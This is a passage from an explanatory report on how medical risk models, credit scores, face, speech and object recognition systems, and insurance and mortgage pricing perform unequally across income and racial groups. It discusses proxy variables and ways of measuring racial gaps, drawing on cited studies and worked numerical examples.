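The models did worse for low-SES patients in seven of these eight comparisons. The exception was Naïve Bayes in the larger cohort, but it too did worse for low-SES patients when the researchers used the national ADI. Most of the gaps are small. Liu and colleagues report the differences as statistically significant, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all eight comparisons.

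They also estimate that the largest gap in the table, 6.9 percentage points, would mean 69 more misclassified people for every 1,000 low-SES patients screened. Because the balanced error rate gives equal weight to errors among patients who develop dementia and errors among those who don't, that estimate would be right only if half the patients developed dementia.

Averages for the whole cohort hide a difference between men and women in how error rates vary with SES, as measured by HOUSES. In the smaller cohort, the random forest's balanced error rate was 38% for low-SES men and 27% for high-SES men. Among women, it was 28% for the low-SES group and 33% for the high-SES group. The other three models also did as well or better for low-SES women than for high-SES women. The general account of sparse records does not predict this pattern.

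It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from missing information. In the smaller cohort, patients classed as low-SES by HOUSES averaged 0.17 years without a visit over five years, compared with 0.12 for the others. This is a small difference among people who averaged about 80 to 90 visits each. When the researchers used the Minnesota ADI instead, low-SES patients had fewer years without a visit than the others (0.11 compared with 0.14), yet all four models still did worse for them. Counting these years is a crude test, since a year with one hurried visit counts as complete, but here it gives little support to the missing-records explanation.

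There are at least two other explanations. Low-SES patients made up a minority of the training data, so the models may have fitted the patterns of richer patients. In the larger cohort, where the label was a diagnosis code, doctors may also have missed more dementia cases among poorer patients. A model that correctly flagged one of these undiagnosed people would be marked wrong. The study may also understate the problem, because it left out anyone without a record in the five-year window and some people without enough follow-up. These excluded people are likely to include those with the most fragmented care.

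### Adding artificial patients

Liu and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps by "oversampling", or adding artificial low-SES patients to the training data until the two groups were the same size. The software made each artificial patient by picking a real low-SES patient, finding similar patients and blending their records. The researchers kept the artificial patients out of the test data.

They did this separately for each measure of SES. The table gives the results for the random forest in the smaller cohort. Each figure is the percentage by which the balanced error rate for low-SES patients exceeded the rate for high-SES patients. A negative figure means the model did better for low-SES patients.

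| Training data balanced on | Gap by national ADI | Gap by Minnesota ADI | Gap by HOUSES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.4% | 30.3% | 8.1% |
| National ADI | −5.8% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Minnesota ADI | −30.4% | 3.9% | −2.0% |
| HOUSES | 25.1% | 15.9% | 2.2% |

Balancing on a measure narrowed the gap on that same measure for every model in both cohorts. It often, but not always, narrowed the gaps on the other measures. Balancing on HOUSES tripled the gap by national ADI, and balancing on the Minnesota ADI reversed that gap and made it large.

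One reason is that the measures classify different people as low-SES. Of the patients whom HOUSES classified as low-SES, only 12% were also low-SES by the national ADI and 40% by the Minnesota ADI. Artificial patients modelled on one measure's low-SES group may not closely resemble another's.

Chance is another likely reason. The smaller cohort's test data included only about ten low-SES dementia patients by the national ADI, so one more missed patient would be enough to raise the gap from 8% to about 25%. The larger cohort, with roughly 330 low-SES patients in its test data, gives better evidence that balancing can widen the gap. In that cohort, balancing on the Minnesota ADI increased the logistic regression's gap by national ADI from 5.6% to 9.3%. Liu and colleagues did not test whether any of the changes were statistically significant.

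Oversampling usually made the models slightly less accurate overall. It also adds no new information, so if doctors never recorded how poorer patients' memories were changing, artificial copies of those patients will have the same blanks. In *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko (2021) warn that the yes-or-no entries common in medical data are hard to synthesise without "overfitting", where a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold for new patients.

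### Noise in credit scores

The best evidence on sparse records comes from lending, where the samples are much larger. Blattner and Nelson used anonymised credit reports for 50 million Americans from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, covering 2009 to 2017. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among people who applied for mortgages. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by the bureau's estimate of income.

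Credit scores are hard to test because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether each applicant, approved or not, fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, in the next two years.

The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who will default as riskier than a randomly chosen person who will not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

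This gap seems to come mainly from what the credit reports contain, rather than from the model. Blattner and Nelson tested whether the score fits the majority best, or would improve if the law let it use race. They built their own models from as many as 219 items in the credit reports. They trained separate models for each group, and also gave smaller groups more weight in a shared model. Neither change made much difference to the gap.

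The score was much better at ranking people with fuller files. Its AUC was 0.85 for people with 10 to 14 accounts and 0.72 for people with one or two, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The score was also worse at ranking people who had defaulted before. Its AUC was 0.82 for people who had never defaulted and 0.72 for those with a serious default, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have a serious default.

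Differences in file length, past defaults and account types explained 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap, depending on the group. This estimate is rough, and not all of that share is due to missing information, since a file full of missed payments isn't sparse. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson suspect that a first default is harder to predict for people with unstable incomes. If so, some of the gap would remain even with complete files.

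### What better scores would change

Blattner and Nelson then simulated a mortgage market in which credit scores were equally precise for every group. They estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of the noise in other applicants' scores. Removing that difference raised the approval rate for minority applicants by 8 percentage points, from about 35%, and closed about half of the gap in approval rates between them and other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from approving people whom a fully informed lender would have approved.

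For low-income applicants, equal precision narrowed the approval gap by only 0.8 points. Better information helped lenders find good applicants with poor records, but it also revealed risky applicants who had been getting approved. The approval gap fell by about half only for minority applicants, although the study's abstract describes disparities falling by that much for disadvantaged groups in general. The low-income estimate is also less reliable, because the researchers' method for identifying borderline applicants worked less well for that group.

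These results come from a model of lending, and they do not change the real differences in default risk. But they suggest that noise accounts for a substantial part of the racial gap in mortgage approvals, and that refusals can perpetuate it. Someone who is refused a loan cannot build the repayment history that would have made the next score more accurate.

### Thin files in newer data

Fewer Americans lack a credit record than researchers used to think. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, estimated that 25.9 million adults had no record in 2010. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, cut that figure to 13.5 million, mainly because the original database left out people whose files held only items such as debt collections or closed accounts. By 2020, 2.7% of adults had no record, and another 9.8% had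 a record that was too short or too old to score, so about one adult in eight had no credit score. The bureau has not yet published a new breakdown by race or income.

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, raise a more serious challenge to the idea that thin files explain unequal credit. They linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people, which gave them self-reported race and parents' actual income. By age 30, 94% of Black people and 93% of people from the poorest fifth of families had a credit file, compared with 91% of all people that age. Black 30-year-olds had 10 accounts on average and White 30-year-olds had 11. Averages can hide a minority with very short files, and mortgage applicants are not typical of the population. Even so, differences this small can't explain much of the gap in scores, and missed payments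 explained far more of it.

The scores were also too generous to disadvantaged groups on average. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years. The figures were 54% for people from the poorest fifth of families and 43% for those from the richest fifth. Bakker and colleagues showed that an earlier study by the company behind the score had found no such racial difference mainly because it estimated race from postcodes.

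Noise can produce both this finding and Blattner and Nelson's, though the two may seem to conflict. A score based on little information about two groups will pull both towards a shared average. If one group defaults more often, its members will, on average, look safer than they are, while the reliable payers among them will still look riskier than they are. Blattner and Nelson's simulations produced this pattern from noise alone. It also fits the newer finding that the racial difference at a given score is largest among people in their early to mid-twenties, who have had little time to build a history. But the difference never disappears, so short histories cannot be the whole explanation.

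### Would alternative data help?

Lenders and regulators have hoped that "alternative data", such as records of phone bills, utility bills, rent or payday loans, would help people with short credit files. For example, someone who has never had a credit card may have paid the electricity bill on time for ten years.

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect such data to close the gaps between groups. When Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records to their models, the accuracy gap did not narrow. One likely reason is that people who take payday loans are often already behind on ordinary debts, so the new records repeat what the old ones show.

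Bakker and colleagues found that unpaid phone and utility bills passed to debt collectors were the most common source of serious delinquency among young adults. More than 36% of Black 30-year-olds had late payments on non-medical collections, which were mostly such bills. A fuller record of these payments would help people who have always paid, including many Black and low-income people whom lenders now refuse. It could also lower the scores of people whose late payments had never reached a debt collector, and it might widen the average gap even if it made individual scores more accurate. Neither study tested rent payments or bank balances, which might do better.

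Lenders could also gather the missing information themselves by lending to some people with low scores and learning from who repays, a possibility raised in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about Blattner and Nelson's work. This would produce evidence about the people whom existing records describe worst. However, some of these borrowers would default and end up with worse credit files than before.

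## Systems that recognise faces, speech and household objects

Recognition systems work directly from photographs or recordings, unlike credit and medical models, which use records that often have gaps for poorer people. Recognition systems can still be less accurate for some people's faces, voices or belongings than for others'. Their accuracy depends on the training examples, the quality of the camera or microphone and, for faces, the threshold for declaring a match.

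### Two kinds of mistake with faces

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists, and gives the pair a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold that the system's owner has chosen, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. The score is not a probability, and each developer uses its own scale.

A face recognition system can make a false match between photographs of two different people, or fail to match two photographs of the same person. The harm from either error depends on whether the system checks one claimed identity (a "one-to-one" check) or searches a whole database.

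| Use | False match | Failure to match |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one check at a passport gate | An impostor gets through | A genuine traveller has to wait for an officer |
| Search of police photographs | An innocent person in the database becomes a suspect | A culprit escapes notice |
| Live street cameras checked against a watchlist | Police stop an innocent passer-by | A wanted person walks past |

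Failures to match and false matches have different causes, according to *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Failures to match depend heavily on photograph quality. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera that nobody adjusts for height will photograph very tall or short people at an angle. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from certain groups. Too few faces from a group in the training data can cause this.

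Searching a database magnifies small differences between groups in the rate of false matches. If f is the chance that the system matches two different people, and the database holds N people from the same group as the person in the photograph, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With 100,000 people and an f of one in a million, that chance is about 10%. If f is ten times higher for another group, the chance is about 63%. The formula does not fit every product, since some search algorithms do more than compare the faces one by one.

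### From Gender Shades to the newest American tests

Public concern about these systems owes much to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, but Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says the study prompted NIST to examine recognition as well.

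In 2019 NIST reported that most of the algorithms it had tested performed differently across demographic groups. Defenders of the technology cite other findings from the same tests. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* notes that false match rates for East Africans were up to 100 times the baseline, but that nearly all rates were still below 1%. Such rates are much more reassuring for a passport gate than for a search, since a rate of 1% would make a false match almost certain in a database of 1,000 similar people. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology think tank ITIF, makes the stronger point that some highly accurate search algorithms had differences in false positives too small for NIST to detect.

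Large differences between algorithms persist. For its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, NIST searched a database of border photographs covering about 350,000 people, using country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. In the examples it highlights, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database returned a wrong person about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women, and searches for West African women did so about 19 times as often. In another example, rates were no more than three times those for Eastern European women.

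These ratios partly reflect who was in the database. Compared with Eastern European women, it held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave more chances for a wrong match, but only 0.4 times as many West African women. Dividing the ratios by those figures, as a rough correction, gives about 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women.

One-to-one checks show the same problem. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) presented results for one algorithm at a single fixed threshold. In the 20 to 35 age group, it falsely matched pairs of men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

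Face recognition algorithms now fail much less often to match two photographs of the same person. Grother showed that recent algorithms, given a 2014 photograph of him in full profile, could find his 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people. He also warned about organisations that keep using old algorithms, as British police did.

### What the British tests found

British police use software from the company Cognitec to search more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Government scientists tested that software with 401 actors, extras and police cadets who volunteered for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test database held about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

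When a volunteer's photograph was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but results varied widely when the volunteer was not in the database. The table shows how often those searches wrongly returned someone, at four thresholds. The last column shows how often, at the strictest threshold tested, the software found a volunteer who was in the database.

| Volunteer in the photograph | Wrong person, 0.85 | Wrong person, 0.80 | Wrong person, 0.75 | Wrong person, 0.70 | Right person found, 0.90 |
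|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 90.5% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% | 90.1% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women returned wrong matches about 100 times as often as searches for White women. The test included only 60 Black women, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the gap between Black and White volunteers is much too large to be chance. At 0.90, the software made no wrong matches but missed more Black volunteers than White or Asian ones.

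Poverty is an unlikely explanation for these gaps, because the volunteers posed for the same kinds of photograph, taken with the same equipment. This is a clearer case of a racial gap that is not caused by income than any in the medical or credit studies.

In this kind of search, a false match harms the person wrongly picked from the database, who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the photograph. The laboratory estimated which people the system would wrongly return if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women made up about 1% of arrests but 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates. The actual shares will differ because the real database, unlike the test one, is not balanced.

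### The choice of threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, a year before the public did, and ordered a higher threshold for matches. The chiefs reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

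That fall is evidence of harm to police work only if many of the lost leads were correct, and the figures do not separate correct leads from wrong ones. In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of people found from 99% to 92%. Real crime photographs are often of lower quality, so police may have lost a larger share of correct matches. The Home Office and police chiefs would not disclose the threshold in use. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, had not known about the bias, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

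A newer algorithm did far better on the same photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on the product's scale. At a looser threshold of 2,010, searches wrongly returned someone for 9.1% of Black women and 3.2% of White women, although the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. The Home Office bought this algorithm and expected to start using it in 2026. In November 2026 it announced new laws and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

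The clean result may not apply to security footage, because the test photographs were sharp and mostly well posed. Grother showed that very low-resolution images of different people can produce high similarity scores. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (November 2026) tested software on artificial faces in simulated security video. One system's false match rates for Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces were 2 to 2.5 times the average.

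Live cameras pose a different risk because a false alert can lead police to stop someone in the street. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the system as volunteers walked through crowds in London and Cardiff. With a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, and a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 people. At that rate, a busy day on Oxford Street, with 38,000 passers-by, would produce about seven false alerts.

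The laboratory judged the system equitable at that threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But the test produced only seven false alerts, involving three people, so it could easily have missed a large difference. At a threshold of 40, with the full test watchlist of 180,000 faces, the false alert rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for White women.

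### From a match to a wrongful arrest

When police search without a similarity threshold, the software returns the most similar faces in the database, even if the culprit is not there. Everyone it returns may be innocent. A match is therefore a lead, and an officer should look for separate evidence before making an arrest.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face search wrongly identified him. He later showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges. His lawsuit alleges that the detective failed to verify his identity, although the department's policy treated matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the case go ahead in November 2026, ruling that an uncorroborated match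 cannot justify an arrest.

Police have arrested other people after faulty facial recognition matches. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail, and her lawsuit alleges that North Dakota police had no evidence to support the match (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*). One man arrested there lost his freedom and $45,000. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) links his case to weak investigation as well as the faulty use of a match.

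Showing a witness the matched photograph is a poor way to check a face recognition result. The software selected that person because they look like the culprit, so the witness may make the same mistake. Phone records, receipts or an alibi would provide more independent evidence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen. Most of the people in the early publicised cases were Black. These counts are not enough to calculate a rate for each racial group, because they omit cases that never became public and the number of searches police ran. British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from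 searches of the national database by November 2025, but that does not show how many innocent people they questioned.

### Speech

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person spoke. If someone says 20 words and the transcript gets two wrong, drops one and adds one, the rate is 20%.

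In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and White Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The two groups' interviews came from different collections, so differences in the recordings may have contributed to the gap.

Speech systems have since improved, but training on much more data has not reliably closed the gap between dialects. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites a comparison of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. Across eight sets of recordings, the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of speech, still performed unevenly for speakers of African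 American English in 2024 tests.

A speech system responds to pronunciation and grammar, so it may work better for a Black speaker of mainstream English than for a White speaker with an unfamiliar accent. Comparing dialects also does not show whether the system works less well for poorer speakers than for richer speakers of the same dialect.

### Household objects

Tests of object recognition do measure income. They often use Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of everyday items such as toothbrushes, stoves and soap from homes in 63 countries. Each photograph comes with the household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices and family size. These incomes range from about $27 to $19,671.

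*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six systems on photographs of household items from different countries. Accuracy was about 10% lower for items from homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those from homes with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. A likely reason is that the same item can look quite different in a poor home. A model trained mostly on pictures of soap in pump bottles may not recognise a bar of soap on a stone. Image resolution is a less likely cause, because it varies little between locations, according to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023).

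There is no clear evidence that vision-language models, which connect images with text, have closed this gap. *Bridging the Digital Divide* examined how these models' performance varied with income. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024) tried prompts that mentioned language, location or economic circumstances, and *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabelled the photographs by what each object is for. Researchers were evidently still looking for remedies in late 2025, but none of this work shows how large the gap is in the newest models.

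The results also reveal little about poor people in rich countries. An American family of two adults and two children at the official poverty line has about $1,300 a month on Dollar Street's scale, which adjusts for family size. That would put its home in the richer half of the collection, which starts at $685 a month.

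## Proxy variables, and how much of a racial gap runs through income and wealth

Lenders and insurers usually leave race out of the models that score their customers, as do many developers of medical software. This protects people less than it might seem to, because models can still use proxy variables, which are inputs that carry information about race or socioeconomic status even though the model receives neither directly.

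### Why deleting race does not remove it

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two postcodes. In both postcodes, suppose 5% of White applicants and 10% of Black applicants default, perhaps because the Black applicants have less in savings.

| Postcode | White applicants | Black applicants | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 100 | 45 + 10 = 55 | 5.5% |
| South | 200 | 800 | 10 + 80 = 90 | 9% |

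The lender deletes race and trains a model on postcode alone. Everyone in North gets a score of 5.5% and everyone in South gets 9%. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 8%, it turns down 800 of the 900 Black applicants (89%) and 200 of the 1,100 White applicants (18%). If the model used race, the lender would refuse every Black applicant and no White ones. Deleting race therefore narrows the gap but leaves most of it in place, and the lender now refuses the 200 White applicants in South, whose risk is only 5%.

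Postcode predicts default in this example only because it stands in for race. If instead a factory in South had closed and 9% of residents of either race defaulted, the lender would have the same model and refuse the same people. An analyst can tell the two situations apart by putting race back into the calculation as a test. The effect of postcode drops from 3.5 percentage points to zero if it only stands in for race, but stays at 3.5 points if the factory closure caused the defaults.

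Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied this kind of test to car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois companies. They found that auditors had been judging the drop by the wrong standard. If b₁ is an input's effect without race in the calculation and b₂ is its effect with race, the uncertainty of the drop is

Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2Cov(b₁, b₂)

Both estimates come from the same prices, but the usual method omits the last term, which treats them as if they came from unrelated data. It therefore overstates the uncertainty and misses real drops. The usual method flagged none of the 34 insurers. The corrected formula found a statistically significant drop at all 34, and the drop was large enough to flag at 16. Quotes in minority ZIP codes were $34 to $158 a year higher than in White ZIP codes with comparable risk. Huang and Hooker offer these results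 as an illustration, because their data describe ZIP codes rather than individual drivers.

Deleting the postcode as well may not be enough. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) explains that a model can in effect rebuild the missing attribute from other inputs that look neutral.

### Race in vital signs

Some proxies are much harder to spot than an address. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, tested whether a model could infer race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They used records from American intensive care units, matching 844 Black patients with 844 White patients by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The best model had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

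Much of the signal seems to come from the pulse oximeter, which estimates oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin. Skin colour affects the reading. With oximeter readings and no blood pressure data, the AUC was 0.72. It fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced those readings with oxygen measurements from a line in the patient's artery. Blood pressure also carried some information about race, roughly the same amount whether staff measured it with a cuff or in the artery.

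Age does not explain the model's ability to distinguish Black patients from White patients. The Black patients were a few years younger, but the AUC was 0.78 in a smaller set of patients whose ages matched exactly. Among patients with heart failure, the model did no better than chance.

A model that can infer race when trained to do so will not necessarily infer it when trained to predict something else. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained a model with and without race to predict which emergency patients a Boston hospital would admit. Both versions were right 76.8% of the time. Adding race raised the predicted chance of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points for White patients, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. The other inputs, which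 included vital signs, had therefore not fully replaced race.

### A college's default rate and a driver's premium

A proxy can look like an ordinary measure of risk. Until September 2017, the student lender Earnest scored refinancing applicants partly on the average default rate at their college. An applicant who had never missed a payment could lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement document, alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. It also alleges that Earnest did not test its models for such effects and designed a later model at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. Copying those decisions could carry the proxy's influence into the new model.

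Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement document does not include the size of the racial gap. Colleges with high default rates probably also have poorer students, so the input may have been a proxy for class as much as for race.

Washington, DC, bans car insurers from setting prices by location, the best-known proxy for race, but a racial gap in premiums has remained. *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, a report by the D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking, estimated drivers' race from their names and addresses and found that Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year, while White drivers paid $705. Adjusting for age, driving record, claims history and several other factors reduced the gap only from $326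 to $271. The department suspected that credit-based insurance scores and discounts for homeowners contributed to the gap, but it had not collected data on either.

Insurers paid out 2.38 times as much for the average Black driver as for the average White driver, while Black drivers' premiums were only 1.46 times as high. Black drivers therefore paid about 39% less for each dollar of losses, which is a serious argument for the insurers. NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, said the study did not support the idea that protected groups face unfair discrimination. But higher losses do not prove worse driving, and the department wants to find out whether the city's roads contribute to those losses. A careful driver with poor credit could also pay too much even if credit scores predict losses well on average.

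People in the industry disagree about what proxy discrimination is. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of American state legislators, limits the term to the deliberate use of a neutral factor to discriminate. Ruzicka, Gomez and colleagues point out in *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (2025) that algorithms can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

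A discount for homeowners can widen the racial gap even though it costs Black and White tenants the same amount, because 74% of White households owned their homes in the 2013 figures the department cites, compared with 45% of Black and Latino households. Whether to call the resulting gap racial or economic depends on whether one compares all households or only tenants.

### Three ways to measure a racial gap

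Researchers have studied this question most thoroughly for mortgages. In 2023 American lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for ordinary home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants, according to federal figures in Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), *Hidden in the Reasons*. The total gap, before any adjustment for applicants' finances, is 10.8 percentage points.

A smaller invented example shows how to bring finances in.

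| Finances | White applicants | White refusals | Black applicants | Black refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 4 (5%) | 50 | 3 (6%) |
| Weak | 20 | 4 (20%) | 50 | 13 (26%) |
| All | 100 | 8 (8%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

The total gap between Black and White applicants is 8 points. The gap is 1 point among applicants with equally strong finances and 6 points among those with equally weak finances. The rest of the total gap comes from differences in finances, because half of the Black applicants have weak finances, compared with a fifth of the White applicants.

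Statisticians define these parts by imagining the same applicant in different circumstances. Y is 1 if the lender refuses the applicant and 0 if it approves. In parentheses, 1 stands for Black and 0 for White. M(0) is the finances the applicant would have had as a White person, and M(1) is the finances they would have had as a Black person. Y(1, M(0)) is the lender's decision if it treats the applicant as Black but they have the finances they would have had as a White person. E means the average over all applicants.

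Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The direct effect is the change in refusals if the lender treated people as Black instead of White while their finances stayed as they would have been for a White person. The indirect effect is the further change if the lender still treated them as Black but their finances changed to what they would have been for a Black person. The two add up to the total effect.

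Suppose the lender in the example refused White applicants at the same rates as Black applicants with similar finances. It would refuse 6% of 80 people and 26% of 20 people, or 10 in total. The direct effect is 10 − 8 = 2 points and the indirect effect is 16 − 10 = 6 points, so 75% of the gap passes through finances.

That percentage depends on which step comes first. If the lender applied its White refusal rates to the Black applicants' finances, it would refuse 12.5% of them. Finances would then account for 4.5 of the 8 points, or 56%. Both calculations are valid. They differ because this lender treats Black applicants especially harshly when their finances are weak, and that extra harshness can be attributed either to finances or to unequal treatment.

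Both calculations also assume that applicants with the same finances are alike in everything else that matters to the lender. No file shows how a lender would treat a Black applicant who had the finances they would have had if they were White, so researchers have to estimate this from other people.

An indirect effect of race may not come from poverty, and it may be unfair. Software that doesn't receive race as an input must give the same score to two people whose inputs are the same. If M includes every input, the direct effect of race on the score is therefore zero, even for the lender that refused nearly everyone in South. If M includes only finances, the part of the gap that comes from the postcode counts as direct. The sizes of the direct and indirect effects depend heavily on what the researcher includes in M.

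### What mortgage studies have found

The best recent evidence comes from *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024). The paper uses confidential records of nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019, including credit scores and the recommendation that automated underwriting software made for each application. Three government-backed programs run this software, which predicts the risk of default and is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. Human underwriters make the final decision and often overrule the software.

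| Applicants compared | Black–White gap in refusals | Hispanic–White gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also similar credit scores, debts, income, loan and lender | 2 points | 1 point |

Bhutta and colleagues estimate that following the software's recommendations exactly would still have left the rejection rate for Black applicants about 9 percentage points higher than the rate for White applicants.

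The researchers doubt that the last 2 points are all discrimination by lenders. Among applicants who looked alike in their data, the software was still 1.5 points less likely to recommend approving Black applicants. The software could not have been responding to race, so it must have been responding to something missing from the data, such as cash reserves. Lenders with stricter standards for White applicants also had larger unexplained racial gaps, while the least strict lenders had almost none. This pattern would appear if stricter lenders demanded more of the same missing qualities. Subtracting 1.5 from 2 does not show that discrimination adds half a point, because the 2-point figure already takes the software's recommendation into account.

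Other findings make it harder to clear the lenders completely. The lenders often attributed the extra refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Staff may have given minority applicants less help with the paperwork, and there is evidence that minority borrowers received worse service. In the *Journal of Finance* version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) write that missing risk factors explain the remaining gap "at least partially".

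Several other estimates are much higher. Alicia Munnell and colleagues used detailed loan files from the early 1990s and found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the fall since then to better compliance with the law. More recent studies by Robert Bartlett and colleagues and by Marco Giacoletti and colleagues report gaps of 7 to 10 points, but neither adjusted for credit scores. This is a serious omission because the average score of Black applicants is more than 40 points lower than that of White applicants. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024), which used fuller data, still found gaps between borrowers with similar characteristics. Researchers broadly agree that some gap remains but disagree about its cause.

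They also disagree about whether automation helps. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of the work by Bartlett and colleagues, reports that lenders who met applicants in person refused minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders refused both groups equally often. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear sign that unexplained gaps were smaller at online lenders. They had better data on credit scores, which is a reason to prefer their result.

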